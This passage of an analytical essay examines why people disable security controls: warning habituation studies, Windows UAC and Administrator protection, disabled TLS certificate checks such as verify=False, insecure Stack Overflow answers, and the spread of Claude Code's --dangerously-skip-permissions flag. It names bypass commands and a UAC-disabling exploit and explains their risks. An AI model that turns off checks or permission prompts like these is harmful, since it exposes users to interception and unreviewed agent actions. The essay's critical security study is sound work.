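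A team at Brigham Young University led by Anthony Vance and Bonnie Anderson studied this kind of inattention using other security warnings. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people once a day for five days and tracked their eye movements. Each day they saw 40 security warnings, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half the warnings changed between viewings, gaining a red background or a symbol, or moving as they appeared, while the rest always looked the same.

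Attention dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling through the week, recovering only partly overnight. In their longer 2018 article, Vance and colleagues report that participants' eyes settled on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly. The researchers concluded that the fall is an automatic response of the brain and not "willful carelessness".

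That experiment measured how participants looked at images and did not test their decisions. People need fewer glances to recognise something familiar, and may still respond to it correctly. The participants also viewed 260 images a day while lying in a scanner, with nothing at stake.

The team's field experiment tested students' decisions about which apps to install. Every weekday for three weeks, students visited an Android app store, installed three unfamiliar apps on their own phones and ranked them. The researchers had built the store but told the students it was unconnected with the study and might contain dangerous apps. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app wanted to do. The students had instructions to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on these rules.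 They could lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

Both groups began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, that rate had fallen to 55% among the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among the 47 whose warnings kept changing appearance. Boredom with the task should have affected both groups alike, so the 21-point gap is good evidence that the design of a warning matters.

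These students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation does not require the dozens of prompts that a long session with a coding agent can produce. Showing fewer prompts may slow habituation without preventing it. Repetition can also keep people from noticing changes in a warning's text, and in a UAC prompt the text that matters is the program's name. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others in which only 14% of participants immediately noticed a change in a dialog's text after seeing the dialog repeatedly in quick succession.

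The students still thought the risky permissions were dangerous when the experiment ended, rating their concern at 6.03 out of 7 on average, against 1.97 for the harmless ones. Nobody had asked them the same question at the start, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But people can apparently stop checking for a danger they continue to believe in. Vaughan's explanation, that the sense of danger itself fades, does not fit this well.

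### Windows 7: a slider and silent approval

Fathi promised that Windows 7 would have fewer unnecessary prompts, clearer wording and a more obvious way to control them. Microsoft tested new dialogs that showed where a file came from and highlighted publishers whose identity Windows had verified. In those tests, 83% of participants could explain why they were seeing the new prompt, compared with 13% for Vista's. The improvement is large, but people also pay more attention to a design that is unfamiliar, and Fathi gave no figures for people who had been using the new one for months.

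Windows 7 replaced the on/off switch for User Account Control with a four-position slider, ranging from prompting for every administrative change to never prompting. Users could now reduce the prompts without giving up all protection. The default was the second position, which Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* labels "Notify me only when programs try to make changes to my computer". Under this setting, people could change Windows settings without a prompt, but changes by other companies' programs still triggered one. Microsoft hoped that people would "zero in on the key remaining notifications". Before the release, a Microsoft executive told Computerworld that users would see 29% fewer prompts than in Vista.

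Microsoft reduced its own prompts in two ways with very different effects on security. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* lists more tasks that standard users could do without an administrator's approval. Removing the need for administrator rights makes prompts rarer without weakening protection. In other cases, Windows components still needed those rights, and Windows 7 granted them without a prompt to a list of its own programs. The 29% figure does not show how much each change contributed.

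Critics objected that malicious software could exploit the second change by acting through one of the programs that Windows approved without a prompt. In early 2009, the bloggers Long Zheng and Rafael Rivera demonstrated a simple version on the test release. Their script sent fake keystrokes to the UAC settings panel and turned UAC off, and no prompt appeared because Windows treated this as the user changing a Windows setting. Microsoft then added a prompt for changes to the UAC level, but Windows still approved other components silently. Cross had defended Vista's UAC as a move from "zero click" attacks to a "one click" defense, but an attack through a silently approved program again required no click.

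Little changed for outside developers. Their programs still caused prompts under the default setting, so they still had a reason to write software that did not need administrator rights. Microsoft had exempted parts of its own software from this pressure. The effect on users is harder to judge, because there seem to be no published figures for how many people kept UAC on in Windows 7, or how often they approved its prompts, to compare with those for Vista.

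Windows 8 changed the effect of "Never notify", the lowest setting on the slider. In Windows 7, it turned UAC off, and an administrator's programs all ran with full rights. In Windows 8, it stopped the prompts but kept the two sets of rights. Programs still started with standard rights, and Windows silently granted administrator rights to those that requested them. This gave no protection against malware that requested those rights, but an ordinary program that never did so could not damage the system by accident. Developers also had to keep supporting standard rights, even for customers who hated prompts. Turning UAC off completely required changing a more obscure setting, and doing so stopped Windows 8's new Store apps from working.

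### Administrator protection in Windows 11

Microsoft has since abandoned silent approval in Administrator protection, an optional replacement for UAC's usual way of granting rights. When it is turned on, the user must confirm every administrative action through Windows Hello, with a PIN, face or fingerprint. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) explains that Windows then runs the program under a hidden, separate account and destroys the administrator token when the program ends. The separate account makes it harder for malware to interfere with the administrator version of a program through the user's files and settings, which the ordinary and administrator versions share under UAC.

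Administrator Protection began a gradual rollout on 27 August 2026 and is off by default. Microsoft's release note, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998* (2026), states that it is "not classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft undertakes to fix every bypass of a protection that it classifies this way. The company seems to have been more ambitious earlier, since Brink's tutorial *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11* still includes an older description, apparently Microsoft's, that refers to "a new security boundary". Between that description and the release note, a Google researcher examining a test version at Microsoft's request found nine ways to gain administrator rights without the user's involvement, according to Petri's *Researchers Disclose Design Flaws in Windows 11 Administrator Protection*.

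Developers again have to adapt their programs, because a program running under the hidden account does not automatically see the user's preferences and by default saves documents in that account's folders. In its May 2025 guidance for developers, Microsoft also warned that users may see more prompts now that silent approval is gone. Contributors to the forum thread below Brink's tutorial report that software from AMD, Logitech and Intel already asks for administrator rights when they sign in. One concluded that these companies would need to update their programs, the reaction Cross had hoped for in 2008.

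Others in the thread turned the feature off. Two reported that an update had enabled it without warning, although it is officially off by default, and that they had restored the old UAC setting. Brink, who wrote the instructions for enabling it, advised a reader to avoid it "until it's fully baked". A few enthusiasts' posts can't show how common it is to turn the feature off, as *Maximum PC*'s mistake about Vista showed.

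Administrator protection is now on by default in Microsoft's standard security configurations for businesses, unless the IT department chooses otherwise, according to WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026). Home users may soon get an easier switch. Microsoft was testing one in the Windows Security app but had announced no date for its general release, Huculak reported on 30 October in *I can finally say Windows Security looks like it belongs on Windows* (2026).

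Some companies have already had a reason to turn the protection off. A September 2026 update stopped people without administrator rights from connecting remotely to computers that had it enabled, and Microsoft's temporary workaround was to disable the protection. A preview update in late October fixed the fault, but administrators who used the workaround have to turn it back on themselves.

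## TLS certificate checks: code that turns them off

A programmer who disables TLS certificate checks can expose everyone who uses the program, whereas people who disabled SELinux or User Account Control mainly weakened machines they ran themselves. The program's users usually have no way to notice. TLS is the encryption behind the "https" in web addresses. Many software options and research papers still call it SSL, the name of its predecessor.

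### What the check proves

When a program connects to a bank's server, the server presents a certificate, a file that links the server's name to a cryptographic key. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, a 2012 study by Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, singles out two parts of the certificate check as critical. The program must confirm that the certificate comes from a certificate authority it trusts, meaning an organisation that vouches for servers' identities. It must also confirm that the certificate is for the server name it requested, because otherwise an attacker could present a genuine certificate for their own website.

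Suppose an attacker controls a café's Wi-Fi. When a customer's banking program looks up the bank's address, the attacker answers with the address of their own machine, which presents a certificate the attacker made. A program that checks certificates ends the connection, but one that doesn't will encrypt the customer's password and send it to the attacker, who can decrypt it. The attacker then opens a separate connection to the real bank and passes messages back and forth, so the customer sees the correct balance and no sign of a problem. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack.

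The connection stays encrypted when certificate checks are off, which can mislead even capable developers. *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2013) quotes a developer who inspected an app's traffic with the network analysis tool Wireshark, found no readable text and could not see what the problem was. Encryption protects against someone listening in on the connection, but not against an attacker at the other end of it.

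### From a test server to a released program

Suppose a developer is writing a Python program that sends orders to a payment service. A colleague has set up a test copy of the service at `test.internal` with a self-signed certificate, which anyone can create without a certificate authority. The program uses Requests, a popular library for web connections, and stops with the error `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`. The error is correct, because the program cannot distinguish this server from an impostor.

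Adding `verify=False` to the request makes it work immediately. The `-k` option does the same in curl, a widely used command-line tool for transferring data. Requests prints a warning about each unchecked connection, but one more line of code silences it.

The safer fix is to tell the program to trust that one certificate, with `verify="test-server.pem"` or `curl --cacert test-server.pem`. The developer then has to obtain the file, copy it to every machine that runs the tests and replace it when the certificate expires. `verify=False` needs no file and works with any server. Like `setenforce 0`, it is easy to recommend to strangers, and answers on programming forums often did so.

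When the program is ready, the developer replaces `test.internal` with the address of the real payment service, which has a valid certificate. That certificate would pass the check, so no error reveals that the check is off. A restart undoes `setenforce 0`, but `verify=False` is part of the code and is copied with it. To find it, someone has to read that line or test the program with an invalid certificate.

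Georgiev and colleagues quote a forum user who wanted a program to accept any certificate "because I'm only ever pointing to one server". This reasoning is wrong because the certificate check is how the program confirms that it has reached that server.

### How common it was, and why developers did it

Georgiev and colleagues tested software other than web browsers by diverting its connections to a laptop set up to impersonate the real server. The laptop presented two self-signed certificates, one with the right name and one with the wrong name, and a genuine certificate for an unrelated domain. Whenever a program accepted one, the researchers examined the program's code to find out why.

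The programs that failed included Chase's banking app for Android, an Amazon library for managing cloud servers, and software from Amazon and PayPal that online shops used to send payment details. The researchers did not choose programs at random, so the results show that some critical software had the fault but not how common it was.

Some of these programmers had been trying to turn the check on. In curl's programming library, the option `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` took a number. The default, 2, compared the server's name with the certificate, while 1 checked only that the certificate contained a name. Amazon's programmers set the option to `true`, which curl treated as 1. PayPal had switched off every check in one of its libraries, then made the same mistake as Amazon in the repaired version it released in April 2012. Chase's app, by contrast, replaced Android's check with code that approved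 certificates without verifying who had issued them. The researchers guessed that this code was temporary and somebody had forgotten to remove it.

Fahl's team had meanwhile analysed 13,500 popular free Android apps in a 2012 study, which their later paper summarises. They found that 1,074 of the apps (8%) contained code that accepted every certificate or every server name. Such code may never run, but the apps in which the team confirmed the weakness had between 40 million and 185 million users. For their 2013 paper, they attacked 1,009 popular iPhone apps. The attacks exposed sensitive information in 98 (14%) of the 697 apps that used TLS, so Apple's review of apps before release had not prevented the problem.

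The researchers had also studied 100 Android and 150 iPhone apps in detail. They contacted the 78 developers of the vulnerable ones, and 14 agreed to an interview. Five had disabled the check to work with self-signed test servers and forgotten to restore it. Others wanted to use self-signed certificates in the finished product, in one case because certificates from an authority "cost a lot". One developer exposed all the app's users by accepting every certificate, because some users had blogs with self-signed ones and Android offered no ready-made warning to show them. Two iPhone developers had trusted a software framework that left the check out.

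Most of these reasons concern the burden of the control, as Herley's explanation predicts, and the developers had little to lose because an attack would mainly hurt their users. Vaughan's explanation, in which people grow comfortable with a risk through months of safe use, does not fit the five developers who forgot to remove their workaround. It stayed in place after it was no longer needed, like the Kubernetes instruction to disable SELinux. Only one developer thought that insecure connections should not be taken too seriously, which suggests that most did not consider disabling the check acceptable, even though it was common. But the developers had volunteered to talk to researchers who had just found a fault in their work, so they had reason to sound concerned.

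Telling developers about the danger was often not enough. Three months after the warnings, 21 of the 78 had fixed the fault, 51 had not, and six apps were no longer available. The paper's figure of 73.1% unfixed includes those six, and the figure for the apps still available was 71%. Nine of the 21 fixes came from developers the researchers had helped directly. Five of the 14 interviewees had not fixed their apps.

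### Changing the default in curl and Python

Software makers can turn the check on by default. curl has done this since version 7.10, released long before the 2012 study. Python's standard tools for opening web addresses still did not check certificates in 2012. Their documentation had a warning about this in a bright pink box, but Georgiev and colleagues found programmers using the tools for sensitive connections. A project at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, used one to connect to PayPal.

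*PEP 476* (Gaynor, 2014) proposed that Python check certificates by default, and Python has done so since versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3. Upgrading protected programs whose developers had never thought about certificates, without anyone editing the code.

The change caused trouble on companies' internal networks, where self-signed certificates were common. In the mailing-list debate, Coghlan (2014) called skipping the check there a "really terrible idea" but "incredibly common", and blamed the industry for neglecting usability. Peterson (2014) quotes a message from Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, who had assumed that programmers could disable the check by changing one parameter. When he learned that they could not, he wanted that option added before the default changed in Python 2.7, the older version that many companies still used. Python's *PEP 493* later offered tools that let administrators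 install a newer Python 2.7 without adopting the check at the same time.

An easy way to turn off certificate checks made the new default acceptable, but it also gave developers a short line to copy. The default helps most where nobody has written any code about certificates. For a developer with a self-signed test server, a connection that used to work unverified now fails, which prompts people to write `verify=False`. Reviewers can at least find that line by searching the code, which they couldn't do when the check was simply missing. It is unknown how many Python programs disabled the check after the change.

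A safe default had not protected Amazon and PayPal from curl's confusing option. Stenberg (2012), curl's lead developer, responded to the study on the project's mailing list and attributed its criticism to the option taking three values instead of a yes or no. Later versions of curl treat the values 1 and 2 alike, so the mistake no longer disables the server name check.

### Removing the reason to disable the check

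Cost was one reason for using self-signed certificates in 2013. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed that reason for most public websites by issuing free certificates. Software on the server can obtain and renew them automatically.

Encryption became more common in those years. *Studying TLS Usage in Android Apps* (Razaghpanah, Akhavan Niaki et al., 2017) cites Google's report that the share of connections to its servers using TLS rose from 50% in January 2014 to 85% in April 2017. This is poor evidence for the effect of Let's Encrypt, however, because the period begins almost two years before Let's Encrypt opened, and Google could easily afford certificates for its own servers. The figures also don't measure how many programs skip the certificate check.

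Let's Encrypt can't issue a certificate for `test.internal`, because it covers only names and addresses on the public internet. A company can get around this by giving its test server a name under its public domain, or by running a private certificate authority and installing that authority's certificate on every machine, but both take planning.

Google addressed test servers more directly. Fahl and colleagues had proposed a switch that would turn off the check for one app on the developer's own phone, so that forgetting to turn it back on would not harm users. Android 7, released in August 2016, introduced a similar feature in its Network Security Configuration, a settings file that can replace handwritten checking code. One section of the file lists extra certificates to trust during debugging, and Android ignores that section in the version of the app that users receive. A developer can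 list the test server's certificate there and doesn't have to remove it before release.

Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, looked for these settings in 1,335,322 free apps collected by March 2020. They found the debugging section in 10,085 apps. In another 41 apps, developers had put the certificate of a traffic-inspection tool in the settings for the released version, which is the mistake the debugging section was meant to prevent. The researchers could not tell how many developers of the 10,085 apps would otherwise have disabled the check.

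### Android's new default and Google Play's filter

Android 9, released in August 2018, blocked unencrypted HTTP connections unless an app's settings allowed them. Oltrogge and colleagues found that only about 7% of apps had a custom settings file, and that 88.87% of those apps had weakened the defaults. The second figure is weak evidence that Android's changes failed, because developers who were content with the defaults had little reason to create a file. Most of the weakening consisted of allowing plain HTTP, which is dangerous because it gives up encryption as well as the certificate check, but is a different decision from accepting any certificate.

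The 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later are a fairer test, because the new default applied to them. Of these, 84,060 (15%) used the settings file to allow HTTP again for some or all servers, and 174,369 (31%) allowed it for all servers with a single line in another file. Even if no app appears in both counts, more than half kept the default. Still, a large minority had reversed it in less than two years.

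Some developers allowed HTTP because a supplier told them to. Oltrogge and colleagues found 1,609 apps containing a settings snippet that allowed HTTP everywhere, taken from the documentation of MoPub, an advertising library. In the cases they describe, developers had left in the placeholder address `example.com`. Like Cloudera's customers, these developers were following an installation guide. Oltrogge and colleagues argue that allowing HTTP was usually unnecessary because the servers often supported HTTPS, but their figures are less conclusive. They found working HTTPS connections for 8,935 apps, about a quarter of those that had allowed HTTP for named servers.

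Google also tried to stop developers from releasing apps that accept any certificate. Between May 2016 and March 2017, it announced that Google Play, its app store, would block three kinds of unsafe code. Oltrogge and colleagues tested this by submitting apps with 18 variations of such code, and Google Play accepted 16. One of the 16 did not check certificates at all, and the researchers had named its code "TrustAllTrustManager". Google Play had good reason to accept some of the others, because their unsafe code could never run or ran only when a debugging option was on. But it applied this distinction inconsistently, since one of its two rejections was for an old library whose unsafe code could not run in the test app.

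The researchers also scanned 15,000 randomly chosen apps and found unsafe certificate code in 5,511 of them, or 36.7%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 8% found in 2012, because the two studies used different tools and the earlier one covered only popular apps. The newer tool could not determine whether the code ever ran or whether it came from somebody else's library. The scan does show that Google Play was not keeping such code out as of 2020, though Google may have improved the filter since. Android had also left the old programming interfaces in place, and code written with them could override the settings file, so developers still had the ability that Google had promised to remove.

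### Browser warnings and pages without an override

Browsers let users decide whether to continue past a certificate warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from volunteers' browsers to measure how often they continued. Users continued past 70.2% of warnings in Chrome and 33.0% in Firefox. The Chrome figure is based on millions of warnings, but the Firefox figure is based on far fewer, all shown to users of pre-release versions.

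Firefox users may have been no more careful than Chrome users, because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. That person's click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Many warnings were also false alarms, and people who see mostly false alarms have good reason to expect another. Felt's slide presentation *Improving SSL warnings* lists harmless causes such as a wrong clock on the user's computer or the login page of a public Wi-Fi network.

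Technical knowledge did not seem to make people more cautious about certificate warnings. Users of Firefox's nightly test version, who are probably more expert than most, clicked through 43.0% of them, compared with 32.2% for users of the beta version. Experts may be better at recognising false alarms, or they may be more confident.

Google then redesigned Chrome's warning to make the safe choice stand out and put the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes how the new warning was designed and tested. The share of users who heeded the warning rose from 31% to 58% in a controlled experiment, and from 37% to 62% when Google released it, according to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) show that another design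 in the experiment reached only 32.1%, which suggests that novelty alone did not produce the improvement.

Users still did not understand the danger much better, and *Improving SSL Warnings* says the team "ultimately failed at our goal of a well-understood warning". Users did make safer choices in Chrome's experiment, so a vendor can apparently change what people do without first teaching them why. Microsoft's earlier tests of the Windows 7 prompts had found better understanding but did not show whether people made safer choices.

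HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) lets a website instruct browsers to connect only over HTTPS for a set period, during which the browser offers no way to bypass a certificate error. Browsers also have a built-in list of sites where this rule applies from the first visit. In 2013, users could not override 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's, because of HSTS and certificate pinning, which limits the certificates a browser will accept for a site. Akhawe and Felt counted only warnings that users could bypass, so Chrome's bypass rate left out many important sites where people would probably have turned back. They estimated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers' bypass rates.

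HSTS puts the burden of a faulty certificate on the website's owner, who can fix it. If the certificate expires, returning visitors cannot reach the site, so the owner has a strong reason to renew it on time. However, HSTS works only in software that supports it, and a script containing `verify=False` will still connect to an impostor.

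## Stack Overflow: how insecure answers gain votes and get copied

Stack Overflow, a programming question-and-answer site launched in 2008, is the best-measured example of a forum spreading security shortcuts, because its votes, views and comments are public and researchers can match code in its posts with code in published apps.

### How a shortcut earns votes

The person who asks a question on Stack Overflow can mark one answer as accepted. Other members vote answers up or down, which determines each answer's score, and every upvote earns the answer's author 10 reputation points.

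Suppose a programmer asks why an app won't connect to a server with a self-signed certificate. One answer explains how to make the app trust that certificate. Another offers a few lines of code that make it accept every certificate. The programmer pastes in the shorter fix, sees the error disappear, and accepts that answer. Later visitors with the same error try it, find that it works, and vote for it. The higher score moves it up the page, where more people see it.

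Everyone who tries the code can see within a minute that the error has gone, but they can't easily see that the app has become unsafe, because a connection to the real server looks the same with or without the check. If an attacker later intercepts the app's traffic, the victims are users who never saw the answer, so nobody returns to vote it down. Voting an answer down is also harder than voting it up, since members need 125 points rather than 15, and an expert who spots the danger has only one vote.

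Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) similarly write in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* that many users voted for code that skips certificate checks mainly because it was simple and got rid of connection errors. They inferred this from the posts and did not ask the voters.

### The same amount of secure code, and more that was insecure

A laboratory experiment first published in 2016 tested whether the source of advice affects the code people write. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) described it in a magazine article. They gave 54 people with Android training or experience four features to add to an unfinished app, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and the fourth could use anything. One task was to connect securely to a server whose certificate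 carried the wrong name. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to every task.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Anything | 29 | 19 | 10 |

Developers using Stack Overflow and those using the documentation produced the same number of secure, working solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 14 more solutions that worked but were insecure, while the documentation group more often failed to finish. As a result, 51% of the Stack Overflow group's working solutions were secure, against 86% of the documentation group's, which is usually summarized as Stack Overflow producing less secure code. An unfinished feature is safer for an app's users than an insecure one, but it doesn't help a developer with a deadline.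 Developers using books did better than either group, so people did not have to choose between working code and secure code.

All the participants who could use any resource opened the official documentation, and all but one also visited Stack Overflow. They tended to read the documentation first and paste code from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Thinking about security could also keep participants from finishing. Twenty people mentioned security aloud during the certificate task, and nine of them later gave up because the task was too difficult or would take too long for a study.

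The short time limits may have encouraged pasting, and 89% of participants were students. The 14 professionals completed slightly more tasks than the others, but their code was no more secure. The free-choice group had the conditions closest to ordinary work, and the security of its code did not differ significantly from that of the Stack Overflow group (p = 0.07).

### One snippet in 180,000 apps

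In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) looked for Stack Overflow code in finished products. They collected 3,834 distinct security-related snippets from posts about Android and trained a classifier on examples they had labelled by hand. The classifier rated 1,161 of the snippets (30%) as insecure. The researchers then searched 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for code with the same structure.

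The study found insecure snippets in 196,403 apps, or 15%. One snippet, which replaces Android's certificate check with an empty one, appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. The study is therefore much better evidence that one shortcut had spread widely than that developers generally copied insecure code. Only 441 apps contained a secure snippet for TLS connections, while 183,268 contained an insecure one.

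A match does not prove that the app's developer copied from Stack Overflow. The researchers acknowledge that the code could have reached both places from a third source. Most matches were with code in questions rather than answers. Of the apps with insecure TLS code, 182,659 matched a question and 22,040 matched an answer, with some matching both. Votes for answers therefore can't directly explain most of these matches. People usually post code in a question because they already have it, so this snippet was probably circulating elsewhere too.

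The 30% figure applies only to code that uses security functions. Insecure code is much rarer on the site as a whole. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) cites a study in which Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz searched 529,054 blocks of Python code for six insecure practices. They found at least one of the practices in 3,685 of the blocks, or 0.7%.

### Accepted answers that disable a protection

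*Secure Coding Practices in Java* (Meng et al., 2017) examined 503 posts about Java security. Some concerned cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attack in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request, such as a password change or money transfer, to another site where the visitor is logged in. By default, Spring Security, a popular toolkit for Java web applications, rejects such requests unless they contain a secret token that the attacker's page does not have. It also rejects requests from the application's own pages if they do not send the token.

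Of the 12 posts about CSRF protection, five described a program that had stopped working. The safe fix is to add the CSRF token to the pages, but in all five posts the accepted answer was to disable the protection with `http.csrf().disable()`. One asker wrote that this "solved the issue!!!" Nobody posted a negative comment about the advice, according to *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019). Meng's team also examined 11 posts about TLS, and in nine the accepted answer bypassed the certificate checks.

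Spring Security's default, like Python's later default for certificates, causes failures that developers can fix most quickly by disabling it. Five posts are too few to show how often developers do this, and the study did not check what they eventually released. The researchers concluded that the developers were unaware of the consequences, which is plausible, but a grateful comment does not prove it. Some may have been building services that other programs use without a browser login, and such services may not need this protection.

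### Whether voters prefer insecure answers

Chen and colleagues compared 785 secure answers about Java with 644 insecure ones. They found no significant difference in how the two groups ranked by score (p = 0.97), although the insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for the secure ones. A few very popular insecure answers probably account for that gap, so the averages are weak evidence that voters favour insecure code. The insecure answers also had roughly twice as many views on average. The difference in views was statistically significant, but the effect size was only 0.10, which means that, ties aside, a randomly chosen insecure answer would have more views than a randomly chosen secure one about 55% of the time. In the earlier Android study, insecure answers had a slightly lower average score than secure ones, 4.4 against 4.8.

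The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim, that votes do not help readers tell secure answers from insecure ones. Acceptance does not help either, since askers accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. A high reputation helped slightly at best. Members with at least 20,000 points wrote 208 of the answers, and 34% of those were insecure, compared with 45% of the whole sample. The researchers point out that people can earn their points in subjects other than security.

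Repetition can also mislead careful readers, because someone who compares several similar answers could easily take them as independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues found 32 answers with nearly identical code that skipped certificate checks, and askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in a finished product, six had a comment about the danger, and the other 25 had no warning.

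Some of the repetition came from members reusing their own answers. One member had posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without realising they were unsafe. The researchers checked 103 groups of reused code and found that in 46 of them the code did not directly answer the question. They suspected members were posting it to earn points.

The researchers studied only code that appeared on the site more than once, so the 45% figure may not apply to all security answers. They also counted outdated encryption as insecure, and some answers recommended methods whose weaknesses became known only after the answers were posted. The older answers also had more time to collect votes.

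### Whether votes cause copying

Fischer's team compared the quarter of insecure snippets that appeared in the most apps with the quarter that appeared in the fewest. Answers in the top quarter had an average score of 7.21, against 6.37 in the bottom quarter. They also had more views, 11,915 against 7,805.

Higher scores may not have caused the extra copying. An answer to a common problem attracts more visitors, and therefore more votes and more copying, even if nobody looks at the score. Copying may also lead to votes, if people come back to vote for code that worked for them. To settle the question, researchers would have to give similar answers different scores at random and track which ones developers copied, which none of these studies did.

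Google's search ranking, as well as votes, influences what developers see. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) note in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* that most developers begin looking for code with a Google search.

The same problem affects the Android study's finding that insecure snippets appeared in more apps when their comments contained a security warning. The snippet found in 180,388 apps had such warnings. Insecure answers with warnings averaged 16,534 views, against 10,001 for those without, and a larger audience brings both more critics and more copying. The finding therefore doesn't show that the warnings encouraged copying in the way that the signs about stolen wood apparently encouraged theft in the Arizona park. It does suggest that a warning in the comments is not enough to stop a popular snippet from spreading.

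### Warnings at the moment of copying

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, built a version of Stack Overflow with stronger warnings. It marked insecure code, linked to safer examples and showed a reminder whenever someone copied an insecure snippet. For more than 99% of the insecure encryption examples, the researchers found a secure one on Stack Overflow that served the same purpose.

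The researchers gave 27 people, mostly students, an hour to complete five programming tasks. Sixteen used the modified version of Stack Overflow and 11 used the ordinary one. For the task of making a program trust one particular server's certificate, 77% of solutions from the modified site were secure, against 33% from the ordinary one. For creating an encryption key, the figures were 85% and 40%. The researchers found no effect on whether the code worked.

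Results were poorer for two other tasks. Only 38% of the modified-site group's solutions used a secure version of TLS, and every insecure solution came from code that the site had clearly marked as insecure. When the task was to create a random starting value for encryption, 46% of the group's solutions were secure, and four of the insecure ones reused code that the system had wrongly recommended as safe. A mistaken recommendation may be more harmful than none because it gives readers a reason to stop checking.

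Despite the warnings on the modified site, its users copied insecure code as often, relative to secure code, as the other group did. The groups differed afterwards, when users of the modified site tended to discard the insecure code and look for something else. The researchers credit the reminder that appeared when people copied code. People clicked the links to safer examples only 22 times. But the experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show what the reminder would achieve alone. The one-hour session was also too short to show whether people would start ignoring the reminder, as the students in Vance's three-week experiment increasingly did with app warnings.

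### Showing people what their friends do

In the 2014 Facebook experiment, telling people about their friends' habits led more of them to explore security features. The experiment also measured how many went on to adopt the features. Its eight announcements, seven of which mentioned friends, promoted three optional features, including login notifications.

According to *Increasing security sensitivity with social proof*, more of the people who saw the social announcements adopted the features because more of them had looked at them. Among people who explored a feature, those who had seen an announcement about their friends' behaviour were no more likely to adopt it than the others. A high score on Stack Overflow may likewise draw readers to an answer, which they then keep because the code runs, but the Facebook experiment did not test that.

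Social influence can also discourage people from using security tools. *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)*, a review by Das, Faklaris and colleagues (2022), describes evidence that early users of these tools can seem paranoid to others, which puts people off the tools. In the abstract of a talk, *Social Cybersecurity*, Das argues that social influence helps security features more when other people can see them in use. Certificate checks lack this advantage because nobody notices them when they work.

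Messages can also work without mentioning friends. In *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale*, Golla, Ho and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments on Facebook with an average of 622,419 participants each. Messages that stressed users' responsibility for their own security led over 30% more people to click to enable two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Because one result measures clicks to enable a feature and the other measures exploring one, they do not show which approach works better.

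### From Stack Overflow to AI assistants

These measurements of Stack Overflow date from 2019 or earlier, when developers relied on it heavily. Programmers can now take the same error message to an AI assistant, and *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* argues for switching in its title. None of the studies described here measured how far developers have moved to assistants or other forums, so their figures can't show how often people come across insecure advice today.

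When an AI assistant answers a developer privately, there is no vote score that could mislead the developer, but other users can't add a warning below the answer. The developer can still judge the answer by whether the error goes away. Copying permissive settings for a coding agent gives an equally quick result, because the permission prompts stop and the agent keeps working.

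## Claude Code's --dangerously-skip-permissions: how a flag became common advice

Researchers have matched Stack Overflow advice to the code or habits of its readers, but nobody has done the same for advice about Claude Code's bypass flag. However, most people who recommended the flag dated their posts, and some said who gave them the idea. Their posts show how the advice changed, including whether it kept Anthropic's condition that the flag is only for isolated environments.

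### Summer 2025

The earliest of these posts, "Claude Code Is My Computer", came from the developer Peter Steinberger at the beginning of June 2025. He had been running Claude Code with the flag on an ordinary Mac for two months. He knew that Anthropic's documentation meant the flag for Docker containers without internet access, "yet it runs perfectly on regular macOS", he wrote in a passage quoted by the blog round-up *Claude Code Experience* (2025). He made hourly backups and reported "zero incidents". But Anthropic set its condition because of what an agent might destroy or leak, not because the flag might fail to work on a Mac, and backups don't prevent leaks.

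The post received 111 points on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In the thread, reproduced on the mirror site frontpage, one critic objected that undoing a mistake only works if the user notices it in time. Steinberger answered "No risk, no fun", adding that he ran no critical website and was his own boss. That is a fair defence for someone who would bear most of the losses, but not for a reader who keeps an employer's passwords on the laptop running Claude Code.

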